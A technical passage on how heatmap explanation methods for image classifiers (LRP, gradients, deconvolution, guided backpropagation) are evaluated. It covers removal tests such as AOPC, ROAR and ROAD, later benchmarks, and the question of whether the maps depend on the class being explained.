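The score ends at the same value for both maps, but the first map gets a higher AOPC because the regions that lower the score most when perturbed come earlier in its ranking. AOPC depends only on the order of the regions, so multiplying every value in a heatmap by ten would leave it unchanged.

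### Three image collections and two networks

Samek and colleagues used two existing networks unchanged, each with five convolutional layers, three dense layers, ReLUs and max-pooling. The Caffe reference model was trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, mostly of objects, and they tested it on the first 5,040 images of ILSVRC2012, an ImageNet contest. The other network was trained on about 2.4 million photographs from the MIT Places collection to recognise 205 kinds of scene. They tested it on 5,040 other MIT Places images and 5,040 images from SUN397, a separate collection of scenes.

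The regions were squares of 9 by 9 pixels, about the size of the networks' filters. Each covered 0.157 percent of the image, and the test destroyed the first 100, or 15.7 percent. Every pixel in a destroyed region got a random colour, with all colours equally likely. Because the colours were random, Samek and colleagues repeated the process ten times. Testing one ranking method on one collection therefore required about five million runs of the network, so they stopped at 100 regions.

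The researchers made each heatmap for the class the network had predicted. For LRP, they used three settings from the original paper: α2β1, and LRP-ε with ε = 0.01 and ε = 100. For sensitivity maps and deconvolution, they tried two ways of combining each pixel's colour-channel values into one score, the largest magnitude and the Euclidean length. As a baseline, they destroyed regions in random order.

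LRP had the highest AOPC on all three collections. LRP-ε did slightly better than α2β1, but Samek and colleagues add in the 2017 journal version that ε = 100 did much better than ε = 0.01. Deconvolution came second and clearly beat random order. The first eight heatmaps for each collection gave a similar impression. On scenes, the sensitivity maps looked almost random, while LRP and deconvolution picked out structures such as the outline of a volcano or the arch of an abbey.

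Sensitivity maps beat random order on MIT Places, at least in the first steps, but did worse than random order on SUN397. The same network classified both collections. Samek and colleagues attribute the difference to SUN397 photographs being unlike those the network was trained on. They argue that the gradient therefore describes small variations of the score in an area where training had not shaped the network properly. They expect this to affect LRP and deconvolution less because those methods explain larger features.

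They did not test this explanation, and it seems incomplete. If the gradients were meaningless, the maps should be noise and do about as well as random order, not worse. Random order may do better partly because it scatters the damage over the whole picture, whereas the top regions of a heatmap may lie close together and leave other evidence intact.

Deconvolution's second place also depends on the size of the regions. In an appendix to the journal version, Samek and colleagues repeated the test with squares of 1, 3, 5 and 19 pixels per side. LRP-ε was best at every size, with a new setting, ε = 1, which beat both larger and smaller values. But deconvolution beat the sensitivity map only at 9 and 19 pixels. Samek and colleagues point out that deconvolution maps contain many patterns that look like the network's filters, which are up to 11 pixels wide. Destroying a whole pattern weakens the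 filter's response much more than destroying a few of its pixels. LRP's first place is therefore more robust than the order of the other two methods.

### Four ways to destroy a region

A good method for destroying an image region removes its information without adding misleading structure or making the image too unlike a real photograph. These aims conflict because a region that looks natural may still contain usable evidence. In the 2015 version, Samek and colleagues compared four methods on SUN397.

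| Option | What replaces the region |
|---|---|
| Uniform | Random colours, all equally likely |
| Dirichlet | Random colours drawn to match the colour statistics of real images |
| Constant | The average colour at each position over all images |
| Blur | The same pixels, smoothed with a Gaussian filter |

They ran the removal test twice, once from the most relevant region down and once from the least relevant up. With a good map, the score should fall quickly in the first case and slowly in the second. They measured the average gap between the two scores, called the area between the perturbation curves (ABPC). In the earlier example, the first map left scores of 7, 4 and 3. If destroying the least relevant regions first leaves 10, 9 and 9, the gaps are 3, 5 and 6. Including the gap of zero before any region is destroyed, the ABPC is 14/4 = 3.5.

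Blurring even the most relevant regions hardly lowered the score, and replacing them with a constant colour didn't lower it abruptly either. Both kinds of random colour produced much larger gaps, and Samek and colleagues used uniformly random colours for the main experiment.

Random colours also lowered the score faster when the test began with the least relevant regions. Some of the drop in the main experiment may therefore come from the network's reaction to patches of coloured noise, which were absent from its training data, rather than from the loss of evidence. In 2015 Samek and colleagues wanted to keep the damaged image close to real photographs, but in the journal version they count testing the network on unnatural images as an advantage of uniform colours. *Analyzing and Validating Neural Networks Predictions* (Binder, Samek and colleagues, 2016) suggests more advanced replacements,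 such as seamlessly blending in parts of other images.

Another weakness is that they compared the four options using only LRP heatmaps. An option that gives LRP the widest gap may not do the same for deconvolution. That option might still have been the best choice for every method, but the experiment can't show this.

Both measures are still used. *DocXEval* (2026), which evaluates explanations for models that interpret documents, includes AOPC and ABPC among its measures of faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model.

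### Does the test favour LRP?

Samek and colleagues argue that the test does not favor LRP. It assumes that a good heatmap ranks regions by their importance to the classifier, which is independent of conservation, the principle behind LRP. They even think LRP is at a slight disadvantage, because its reference point, a score of zero, is probably not where these networks are most uncertain. They could have retrained the networks to suit LRP better, but preferred to test other researchers' networks as they were.

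They are right about conservation, because the test uses only the order of the regions and so gives no advantage to a map whose values add up to the score. But the test does measure how well a map finds the regions a score depends on, which is what LRP was designed to do. Replacing a region with noise is a large change in a random direction, while the gradient describes small changes and is most useful when someone can choose the direction. Samek and colleagues themselves write that sensitivity analysis "targets a slightly different problem". The results are good evidence that sensitivity maps are poor at finding the regions a score depends on, but not that they are wrong about small changes.

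The treatment of signs is a more serious problem. LRP's signed scores put evidence against the class at the bottom of the ranking, whereas the unsigned scores of sensitivity maps and deconvolution can put it near the top. For example, suppose four regions contribute 6, 3, 1 and −5 to a linear model's score of 5, and destroying a region sets its contribution to zero. We can rank these four correct contributions with or without their signs.

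| Step | Signed ranking | Score | Unsigned ranking | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remove 6 | −1 | Remove 6 | −1 |
| 2 | Remove 3 | −4 | Remove −5 | 4 |
| 3 | Remove 1 | −5 | Remove 3 | 1 |
| AOPC | | 25/4 = 6.25 | | 11/4 = 2.75 |

Dropping the signs cuts the AOPC by more than half, because the second step then removes evidence against the class, which raises the score. Real photographs may contain less negative evidence than this example, and Samek and colleagues did not measure how much of LRP's lead came from the signs.

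Whether a pixel counts for or against the class depends on the pixel's value as well as the gradient's sign, so keeping the sign would not have solved the problem. Gradient × input, which is also signed, was therefore the obvious method to compare with LRP, but Samek and colleagues did not include it. This is understandable for 2015, because Shrikumar and colleagues published the equivalence of gradient × input and LRP-0 only the following year.

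The results for one LRP setting suggest how gradient × input might have done. With ε as small as 0.01, LRP-ε should be close to LRP-0 and therefore fairly close to gradient × input, though the treatment of biases and contrast normalisation could make them differ. Samek and colleagues report that the LRP methods did best on all three collections. If this includes ε = 0.01, gradient × input would probably have beaten the sensitivity map too, and signs and pixel values would account for part of LRP's advantage. The further improvement from ε = 0.01 to ε = 100 must have another cause, most likely the damping of weak units.

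A more recent removal test includes gradient × input, which the first comparison left out, but it uses very different data. *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses* (2026) adapts AOPC to transformers that classify EEG recordings, which measure the brain's electrical activity. LRP maps of individual recordings had the highest average AOPC by a large margin.

The LRP settings were reasonably fair. Samek and colleagues took them from the earlier paper and did not tune them to raise the AOPC, but Bach and colleagues had already tried the same three settings on photographs with a Caffe network, so the choice was informed. The comparison also included two LRP rules, one of them at two very different strengths, whereas the variants of the other methods differed only in how they combined colours.

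Even a perfectly fair removal test would measure only one kind of correctness. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) classify AOPC as a test of dependence because it measures whether disturbing the top-ranked features changes the score. Other criteria test whether those features alone are enough to keep the score high, or whether the heatmap's values predict the size of each change. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these three kinds of criteria can rank the same explanations in opposite order.

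Their proof uses a model with four features and a score of 20. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, so a heatmap with these values correctly predicts the effect of removing any one feature. But removing the first two together lowers the score by 14, while removing the last two together lowers it by 19, because either of the last two can largely make up for the loss of the other. A map that ranks the last two highest would therefore score better on a test that removes the top two features at once. AOPC also counts the drop after the first removal, so the first map would still score higher, at 26/3 against 21/3. So small choices in a removal test can change which heatmap scores higher, even when the model and the heatmaps stay the same.

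### Are simpler heatmaps better?

Samek and colleagues also compared how complex the heatmaps were. They argue that a good heatmap highlights only the relevant parts of an image, so it should contain little noise and compress well. The 2015 version gives the average file size of the heatmaps in kilobytes.

| Collection | Format | Sensitivity | Deconvolution | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN397 | PNG | 183 | 166 | 154 |
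| ILSVRC2012 | PNG | 177 | 164 | 154 |
| MIT Places | PNG | 183 | 167 | 155 |
| SUN397 | JPEG | 25 | 20 | 14 |
| ILSVRC2012 | JPEG | 22 | 18 | 13 |
| MIT Places | JPEG | 25 | 20 | 14 |

LRP maps had the smallest file sizes in every row. On SUN397, they were 16 percent smaller than sensitivity maps as PNG files and 44 percent smaller as JPEG files. LRP also had the lowest image entropy, a measure of how varied the brightness values are. Samek and colleagues calculated it with a standard MATLAB function that counts how often each brightness occurs but ignores where, so shuffling a heatmap's pixels would not change the result.

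These figures confirm that LRP maps are less noisy, but a simple map can still be wrong. A blank image, for example, would have the smallest file but wouldn't explain the classification. Samek and colleagues used complexity only as an auxiliary criterion. Even in that role, it conflicts with their point that the evidence for a class may be spread over the whole image, because a correct heatmap of a cluttered scene might need to be complicated.

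File size also doesn't reflect how differently sensitivity maps performed on two collections in the removal test. They did worse than random order on SUN397 but better at first on MIT Places, yet their average file sizes for the two collections are identical in each format.

### Heatmap quality and training progress

In a final experiment, Samek and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and measured both AOPC and accuracy at several points during training. The two measures rose and fell together. The researchers explain that a well-trained network picks up the relevant structures in an image, while a poorly trained one relies on the image's overall statistics. If so, AOPC could help engineers judge a network without labelled test images, at least when comparing networks of the same design. Samek and colleagues present this as a first observation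 and leave a proper study to later work.

But AOPC can change with the network even if the heatmaps remain equally good. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two linear models that both give an input a score of 1. The four features contribute 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the first model, and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in the second. If we remove the features one by one, starting with the largest contribution, and average the total drop in score after each step, the first model gets 0.75 and the second 0.90. Both explanations are perfect, but the second model gets a higher AOPC because it relies on fewer features.

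Edin and colleagues found large differences between real networks too. For the same set of short texts, the highest AOPC that any ranking could achieve averaged about 0.3 for one language model and 0.8 for another. They did not test image networks, but the linear example applies to any kind of input. Doubling all of a network's logits also doubles an AOPC calculated from them. Part of the link on CIFAR-10 might therefore arise because training makes the scores larger or concentrates them on fewer regions, not because the heatmaps improve.

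The same problem weakens another of Samek and colleagues' conclusions. They inferred that the heatmaps were better on ILSVRC2012 than on the two scene collections because AOPC was higher there. But they also gave a reason unrelated to heatmap quality, which is that cluttered scenes contain evidence almost everywhere, so destroying a few regions lowers the classification score less. The ranking of the three methods is more reliable, because within each collection all three explained the same network and the same photographs.

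## Do later removal tests agree?

Damaging a photograph can lower a network's score either by removing evidence for the class or by introducing a kind of damage the network has never seen. The 2015 comparison could not separate these causes. Later researchers tried to separate them by retraining networks on damaged images or by filling the gaps less conspicuously, and the rankings of some methods changed. The two main studies of these approaches left out LRP. LRP did well in two recent benchmarks, but they test the original network on damaged images, as the 2015 comparison did.

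### Retraining after removal

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a trained ResNet-50 fell from 76.7 percent to 0.5 percent, but new networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5 percent. Most of the fall therefore came from the images being unlike those the first network was trained on, rather than from missing information.

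Hooker and colleagues' test, called remove and retrain (ROAR), uses a heatmap method to rank the pixels in every training and test image. It replaces the top-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of pixels with the average colour, trains five new networks from scratch at each level and measures their accuracy. The faster accuracy falls, the better the ranking. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 ways of ranking pixels on ImageNet and on collections of food and bird photographs.

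The gradient, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients all did worse than a random ranking at every level and on all three collections. They did no better than an edge detector. With 90 percent of the pixels removed, the best and worst of them differed by only 3.6 to 5.2 percentage points, depending on the collection.

The "worse than random" result applies to the signed gradient, not to the usual sensitivity map, which normally shows magnitudes. When Hooker and colleagues squared the values before ranking them, all three methods did slightly better than random. Squaring gives the same order as taking magnitudes, so it can only change the ranking if some of the original values were negative. Averaging the maps of 15 noisy copies of an image, as SmoothGrad does, didn't help. But squaring each map before averaging, or taking the variance across the copies (VarGrad), did far better than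 random.

Retraining solves one problem but creates another, because the heatmap explains the original network and not the retrained ones. Suppose a network recognises a bird by its beak alone, and a perfect heatmap marks the beak. A new network trained on images with the beaks removed may learn to use the feet, so accuracy hardly falls and the perfect heatmap scores poorly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant features can hide a good ranking. A large fall in accuracy is therefore better evidence for a heatmap than a small fall is against it.

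Their own demonstration on artificial data has the same ambiguity. Each example has 16 features, generated from a hidden value $z$ whose sign is the label:

$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10}$$

Only the first four entries of $a$ are nonzero, so only four features carry information about the label. All 16 share the noise $\eta$. Hooker and colleagues removed the 12 uninformative features first, which they consider the worst possible ranking. Accuracy fell quickly when the model was not retrained, but when it was retrained, accuracy stayed level until all 12 were gone. They conclude that the test without retraining gives a bad ranking a good score. But a linear model fitted to these data uses the 12 features to estimate the shared noise and subtract it from the other four, so removing the 12 takes away something the original model uses. ROAR measures what information about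 the label remains in the data, which isn't always the same as what the network relied on.

Hooker and colleagues did not test LRP or deconvolution, and they warn against treating guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients as representative of related methods.

### Clues in the shape of the damage

A retrained network can also learn from where the pixels are missing. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a network that decides whether an object is on the left or right side of an image. A good heatmap marks the object, so the test removes it. But the hole is on the same side, so the retrained network can still give the right answer every time.

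They describe the problem with mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask of removed pixels and $x'$ the image after filling:

$$I(x';C) = I(x';C \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x')$$

The left side limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixel values, which the test is supposed to measure. The second is the information in the mask's shape, and the third is the part of the shape information that the filled image does not reveal.

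In the left-or-right example, the mask alone reveals the class, which is one bit of information if both sides are equally common. The remaining pixels add no information. If the filling is a recognisable colour, the third term is zero and the total is $0 + 1 - 0 = 1$ bit, so a perfect heatmap gets the worst possible result. If the filling hides the mask completely, the third term is 1 and the total is zero, as it should be.

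Rong and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice by training a network on the masks alone, without any pixel values. On CIFAR-10, the network classified almost 80 percent of images correctly using masks from the SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients, compared with 85 percent for a network given the full images.

Their remedy fills each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, weighting direct neighbours 1/6 and diagonal ones 1/12. Where neighbours are missing too, it solves for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't recognise the filling by its exact regularity. A small network trained to spot filled pixels found almost all of them when the filling was a fixed colour, but was much worse at spotting pixels filled by this method.

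Rong and colleagues ranked eight heatmap methods with each version of the test and used correlation to compare the rankings. A correlation of 1 means two versions give identical rankings, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

| Versions compared | Fixed colour | Filling from neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first and least relevant first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most relevant first and least relevant first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
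| With and without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When removed pixels were filled with a fixed colour, which method ranked best depended on the order of removal. With the new filling, the two orders gave mostly the same rankings, and retraining made so little difference that Rong and colleagues dropped it. Their test, remove and debias (ROAD), took 33 seconds for one heatmap method, compared with about 65 minutes for ROAR.

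The new filling also changed the ranking of the heatmap methods. SmoothGrad was the worst of the four versions of Integrated Gradients when the most relevant pixels were removed first and replaced with a fixed colour, but it was the best with the new filling. The squared and variance versions, which had done very well in Hooker and colleagues' tests, came third and fourth. Plain guided backpropagation did badly whether the most or the least relevant pixels were removed first. Rong and colleagues did not test the plain gradient, LRP or deconvolution, so neither repair has settled how LRP compares with the gradient.

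Agreement between tests doesn't prove that they are right, since they may share a bias. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that both ROAR and ROAD favour blurry heatmaps. An earlier ROAR test on CIFAR-10, in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), is consistent with this. When guided backpropagation or Integrated Gradients ranked the pixels, accuracy didn't fall until 70 percent of them had been removed. Methods with smooth maps, including Grad-CAM, a class activation map that uses gradients as weights, did much better. Smoothing the map of one sharper method made it perform as well as Grad-CAM.

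A likely reason is that neighbouring pixels in a photograph are similar. Removing the isolated pixels that one heatmap picks out therefore loses less information than removing a whole patch marked by another, because the remaining neighbours still show what was there. Such a bias would probably help LRP with the z+ rule more than the gradient, even if both ranked regions of the image equally well.

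### Adding up the pixels instead of ranking them

The Sensitivity-n test of Ancona and colleagues removes random sets of $n$ pixels instead of following a ranking, and checks whether the fall in the score matches the sum of the heatmap's values for each set. This tests the size and sign of the values as well as their order. If the set contains every pixel, and an empty image scores zero, the test reduces to a check of conservation.

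LRP-0 and gradient × input must get the same result on a ReLU network without biases, because their maps are identical. No heatmap can pass for every $n$ if features interact. Suppose a network gives an image a score of 1 if it contains both a wheel and a handlebar, and 0 otherwise. Removing either from an image with both lowers the score by 1, so each should get a value of 1. But removing both also lowers the score by 1, and the two values add up to 2. The test can therefore only show how close a method comes for a given $n$. It also uses the original network on damaged images, and *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* raises the usual objection that such images are unlike those the network was trained on.

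In another recent test, from *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient*, Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2026) remove the least relevant $k$ percent of features from one copy of the data and the rest from another. The score is the first copy's accuracy minus the second's, divided by the accuracy on the original data and multiplied by $k/100$. For example, if accuracy is 80 percent on the original data, 70 percent without the least relevant 80 percent of pixels, and 40 percent without the other 20 percent, the score is $0.8 \times (70 - 40)/80 = 0.3$.

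In a later test on large photographs, blurring pixels produced fewer artefacts than other replacements. Samek and colleagues had rejected blurring in 2015 because it hardly lowered the classifier's score. The tests also disagree about Integrated Gradients. Oliva and Lago-Fernández found it the strongest method overall across tabular data, text and images, but Hooker and colleagues had found it worse than random on photographs.

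### Gradients and LRP in a 2026 benchmark

*Playing the Network Backward*, which describes the gradient and the αβ rule as games, also compares many heatmap methods on two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and VGG-16. The test set has 565 ImageNet photographs from 50 classes, with an outline around each object. The paper comes partly from the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute and the Technical University of Berlin, where researchers developed much of LRP.

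The researchers chose settings on 50 other photographs, one per class. For each method, they picked the setting that did best at locating objects and the one that did best at removal, then ran both on the test set. They tried one setting for the gradient, three for SmoothGrad, seven for LRP-ε, 30 for LRP-γ and 544 for their own version of the αβ rule.

That version, the Routing Game, lets the user adjust how much players are rewarded for spreading their choices. With the standard reward, it is the ordinary αβ rule. The tables below include α2β1 with a fixed setting. A second new method, the Stopping Game, is a version of the gradient in which players avoid units whose activity varies a lot under noise. The researchers tested it only on VGG-16.

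The removal test replaces about 1 percent of the pixels at a time with an average value and doesn't retrain the network. The tables give the average logit over the first 20 percent of the steps, so lower is better. Localisation is the share of the heatmap's total magnitude inside the object's outline. For 200 of the photographs, the researchers measured instability by adding noise to the image 50 times and recording the largest relative change in its heatmap. Square brackets contain 95 percent confidence intervals.

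**ResNet-50**

| Method | Tuned for | Removal (lower is better) | Localisation (higher is better) | Instability (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | – | 5.91 [5.78, 6.04] | 0.481 [0.459, 0.504] | 1.448 [1.365, 1.535] |
| SmoothGrad | removal | 5.19 [5.04, 5.34] | 0.544 [0.525, 0.564] | 0.726 [0.706, 0.748] |
| SmoothGrad | localisation | 5.17 [5.02, 5.31] | 0.549 [0.530, 0.569] | 0.735 [0.718, 0.753] |
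| LRP-ε | removal | 4.91 [4.76, 5.05] | 0.637 [0.618, 0.656] | 1.262 [1.224, 1.301] |
| LRP-ε | localisation | 5.14 [4.99, 5.28] | 0.603 [0.584, 0.622] | 1.246 [1.203, 1.292] |
| LRP-γ | removal | 4.43 [4.28, 4.59] | 0.700 [0.684, 0.716] | 0.745 [0.714, 0.777] |
| LRP-γ | localisation | 4.53 [4.38, 4.68] | 0.711 [0.695, 0.726] | 0.633 [0.601, 0.666] |
| α2β1 | – | 4.71 [4.56, 4.86] | 0.693 [0.676, 0.710] | 0.708 [0.651, 0.775] |
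| Routing Game | removal | 4.74 [4.59, 4.89] | 0.674 [0.656, 0.691] | 0.685 [0.629, 0.755] |
| Routing Game | localisation | 4.70 [4.55, 4.85] | 0.719 [0.701, 0.737] | 0.798 [0.749, 0.855] |

**VGG-16**

| Method | Tuned for | Removal (lower is better) | Localisation (higher is better) | Instability (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | – | 10.96 [10.55, 11.37] | 0.522 | 1.212 [1.162, 1.269] |
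| SmoothGrad | both | 9.24 [8.85, 9.63] | 0.533 | 0.641 [0.625, 0.659] |
| LRP-ε | removal | 8.17 [7.83, 8.50] | 0.639 | 1.100 [1.059, 1.143] |
| LRP-ε | localisation | 8.61 [8.26, 8.96] | 0.613 | 1.173 [1.127, 1.223] |
| LRP-γ | removal | 7.89 [7.56, 8.23] | 0.615 | 0.702 [0.675, 0.733] |
| LRP-γ | localisation | 10.07 [9.68, 10.46] | 0.601 | 0.515 [0.489, 0.542] |
| α2β1 | – | 9.49 [9.10, 9.89] | 0.619 | 0.551 [0.526, 0.578] |
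| Routing Game | localisation | 9.64 [9.25, 10.03] | 0.685 | 1.349 [1.273, 1.430] |
| Stopping Game | removal | 12.98 [12.53, 13.44] | 0.598 | 0.543 [0.516, 0.571] |
| Stopping Game | localisation | 13.32 [12.85, 13.79] | 0.597 | 0.278 [0.267, 0.290] |

LRP-γ did best in the removal test on both networks. The researchers ranked pixels by magnitude for every method, so LRP could not gain from putting negative evidence at the bottom of its ranking. In that respect, this is stronger evidence for LRP than the 2015 result. Tuning doesn't explain all of the lead over the gradient, since α2β1 with a fixed setting also beat the gradient on both networks.

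Multiplying slopes by the image does not seem to be enough. Integrated Gradients, which does this with slopes averaged along a path, scored 5.82 on ResNet-50 and 11.89 on VGG-16, about the same as the plain gradient or worse. Reducing noise with SmoothGrad helped much more, closing about half the gap between the gradient and the best LRP-γ setting on each network, though SmoothGrad needs 50 backward passes instead of one.

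The LRP setting also mattered a lot on VGG-16. LRP-γ scored 7.89 when tuned for removal but 10.07, a worse score than SmoothGrad's, when tuned for localisation. Tuning for localisation therefore removed most of LRP's advantage over the gradient. On ResNet-50, the choice of setting made almost no difference.

The Routing Game beat the older LRP rules on localisation, though its lead over LRP-γ on ResNet-50 is only 0.008, which is statistically significant. On VGG-16, *Playing the Network Backward* compares its 0.685 with 0.613 for LRP-ε, but the LRP-ε setting tuned for removal reached 0.639, so the real lead is smaller. Fifty photographs are evidently too few to pick the best setting reliably. Even when tuned for removal, the Routing Game scored 9.07 on that test on VGG-16, worse than LRP-ε. Concentrating relevance inside the outline may therefore discard evidence that the network found elsewhere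 in the photograph.

Other methods beat LRP when the test checks only whether a heatmap's highest value lies on the object. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values for patches of the image, succeeded on 96.5 percent of photographs with ResNet-50, compared with 84.2 percent for LRP-γ. But all pixels in a patch share the same value, so the test counts a success if any of the roughly 1,000 pixels in the top patch lies on the object. If the test instead uses one pixel drawn at random from that patch, KernelSHAP's rate falls to 82.5 percent. Grad-CAM's rate barely changes and stays slightly ahead of LRP-γ's, at 86.2 percent.

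On each network, at least one other method was more stable than LRP. LRP-ε was nearly as unstable as the gradient, which fits the earlier analysis of units close to switching off. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM and two similar methods had instabilities of 0.27 to 0.29, less than half that of LRP-γ. The Stopping Game was the most stable method on VGG-16 but did worse than the plain gradient at removal, so a user could easily mistake its stable maps for accurate ones.

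The size of the removed regions again changed the order of some methods. Grad-CAM did worse than the gradient on both networks when the test removed individual pixels, but better on both when another test removed patches of 39 by 39 pixels until the whole image was gone. LRP-γ had the best result in each test, so its lead is less sensitive to the size of the regions. But neither test retrains the network or hides the damage as ROAD does, so the benchmark doesn't answer the original objection.

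### Which pixels stay important under noise?

In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025), Anani, Lorenz and colleagues compared 12 heatmap methods by how many pixels keep their importance when the image changes slightly. The researchers work at two other German research institutes, the Max Planck Institute for Informatics and CISPA.

They first label the top $K$ percent of a heatmap's pixels "important" and the rest "unimportant". Then they add random noise to 100 copies of the image, compute a heatmap for each, and certify a pixel if they can be confident that it keeps the same label more than 75 percent of the time. A theorem guarantees that the certified labels cannot change under any alteration of the image smaller than

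$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau) = 0.15 \times 0.674 \approx 0.10$$

where $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise, $\tau$ is the threshold of 0.75 and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative probability. $R$ is the Euclidean length of the whole alteration. If someone spread it evenly over the 150,000 numbers in an image, each could change by less than 0.0003, so the guarantee covers only very small changes.

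For LRP, Anani and colleagues combined LRP-ε in the dense layers, the z+ rule in the convolutional layers and the bounded rule for pixels. They tested this combination on four convolutional networks, using 100 photographs that two of the networks had classified with high confidence.

LRP had the second-highest share of certified pixels, behind RISE, which covers an image with thousands of random masks and averages those that leave the score high. Other methods that, like LRP, run backward to the pixels had almost no certified pixels, including the gradient and guided backpropagation. This agrees with the stability results for the z+ rule in the previous sections, and none of the LRP developers took part in the study.

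To test localisation, Anani and colleagues put four photographs of different classes in a grid and measured what share of the certified important pixels fell in the right one. With $K$ at 10 percent, LRP, RISE and occlusion were almost perfect on ResNet-18. But in their main comparison of certified radii on that network, the gradient scored highest among the backward methods at $R = 0.10$, followed by gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and LRP, with guided backpropagation last. Most of the gradient's map was too unstable to certify, so its score is based on the very few pixels it marked consistently, most of which were in the right photograph.

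In a removal test on ResNet-18, the network's confidence fell most steeply after the first step with LRP and RISE. The test removes only certified pixels, which puts methods with hardly any of them at an unfair disadvantage. For these methods, it removes so little that the curve can't fall steeply, even if the pixels are well chosen.

Anani and colleagues also computed heatmaps for the network's last spatial layer instead of the pixels. At that layer, the gradient and guided backpropagation gave almost the same grid pattern for every image and located the right photograph no better than chance. Yet removing the pixels they marked made the network's confidence collapse. Anani and colleagues attribute the collapse to the damage done by the removal, which makes this a clear example of an uninformative map scoring well on a removal test.

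They conclude that LRP and RISE offer the best balance of stability, localisation and faithfulness. The evidence for stability is strong, but the localisation and faithfulness results depend partly on stability, because both use only the pixels that passed the noise test. RISE also needed 6,000 masks for each heatmap, whereas LRP needs one backward pass.

### Deconvolution

None of these studies tested deconvolution. Four included guided backpropagation, but its poor results don't apply to deconvolution. Guided backpropagation also takes into account which units the image activated, so the two methods can rank the same pixels quite differently.

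The 2015 comparison is therefore still the main removal evidence on deconvolution. Deconvolution came second to LRP in that comparison and beat the sensitivity map only when the test removed larger squares. The later findings on blurry maps and region size give more reason to doubt that second place, since deconvolution maps contain patterns about as large as the network's filters. A fair retest would have to vary the size of the regions and how they are filled, and include gradient × input and SmoothGrad alongside the original methods.

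## Do the maps depend on the class being explained?

Most removal tests explain only one class per photograph, usually the class the network predicted. A method that always marks the main object could do well on these tests even if its maps did not depend on the class. One can check for this by explaining several class scores for the same photograph. If the photograph shows a cat and a dog, the map for "cat" should differ from the map for "dog". Class sensitivity is how much a map changes with the class being explained.

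Nie and colleagues concluded in 2018 that guided backpropagation and deconvolution mostly redraw the image and are in principle unrelated to the network's decision. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) made a related criticism of LRP with the z+ and α2β1 rules. If they are right, these methods produce clean maps by leaving out the part of the calculation that distinguishes one class from another.

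### Redrawing the image with random weights

Nie and colleagues took a photograph of a tabby cat and computed maps for VGG-16's top class and for several random classes. The sensitivity map changed greatly from class to class, while the deconvolution and guided backpropagation maps hardly changed. They then computed maps for two random classes on each of 10,000 ImageNet images and measured the distance between each method's two maps. The average distance was much larger for sensitivity maps than for the other two methods.

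To explain this, they analysed an untrained network with random weights. It has one convolutional layer with ReLUs and a dense layer that computes the class scores.

For example, suppose an image patch has two pixels with values (1, 0), and the network has eight filters, two each of (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). In each pair, one filter feeds the class score with a weight of 1 and the other with a weight of −1. The patch activates the four filters whose first value is 1. Each method adds up a different selection of filters.

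| Method | Filters in the sum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The four active ones, half of them with a minus sign | (0, 0) |
| Deconvolution | The four with a positive output weight, active or not | (0, 0) |
| Guided backpropagation | The two that are active and have a positive output weight | (2, 0) |

Guided backpropagation returns a multiple of the patch. It would do the same for any class that gives each pair one positive and one negative weight, so the map doesn't depend on the class.

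In a random network, the filters do not cancel exactly, so the gradient and deconvolution give noise instead of zeros. Nie and colleagues prove this for independent weights that follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $c$. All the filters $w$ that a patch $y$ activates point to the same side as $y$. Their components in other directions cancel on average, which leaves the direction of the patch itself:

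$$\mathbb{E}\big[w \cdot 1(w^\top y > 0)\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}$$

Guided backpropagation multiplies these filters only by positive numbers, so this average remains, whereas the gradient multiplies them by positive and negative numbers equally often, so the average cancels out. Guided backpropagation then puts all the patches back in place, which roughly reproduces the original image. The match is inexact partly because the formula divides each patch by its length, which evens out differences in contrast.

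The averaging works because the filters are small. About a thousand filters of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours are enough to bring the error below 0.1. A dense layer needs far more units because each unit receives the whole image. Even with 70,000 hidden units and an image shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, a dense network gave a worse picture under guided backpropagation than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

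Max-pooling gives deconvolution information it otherwise lacks about which units were active. An inactive unit outputs zero, so it can be the maximum in its neighbourhood only if every other unit there is inactive too. The recorded positions therefore mostly belong to active units, and deconvolution starts to behave like guided backpropagation. The match is never perfect, because some active units have neighbours with larger values and are not recorded. Nie and colleagues suspect that this mismatch causes the odd textures in deconvolution maps. In their random network with 256 filters, only guided backpropagation showed the cat. After they added max-pooling, deconvolution showed it too, and in a random VGG-16 both methods reproduced the cat's fine details.

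### What training changes

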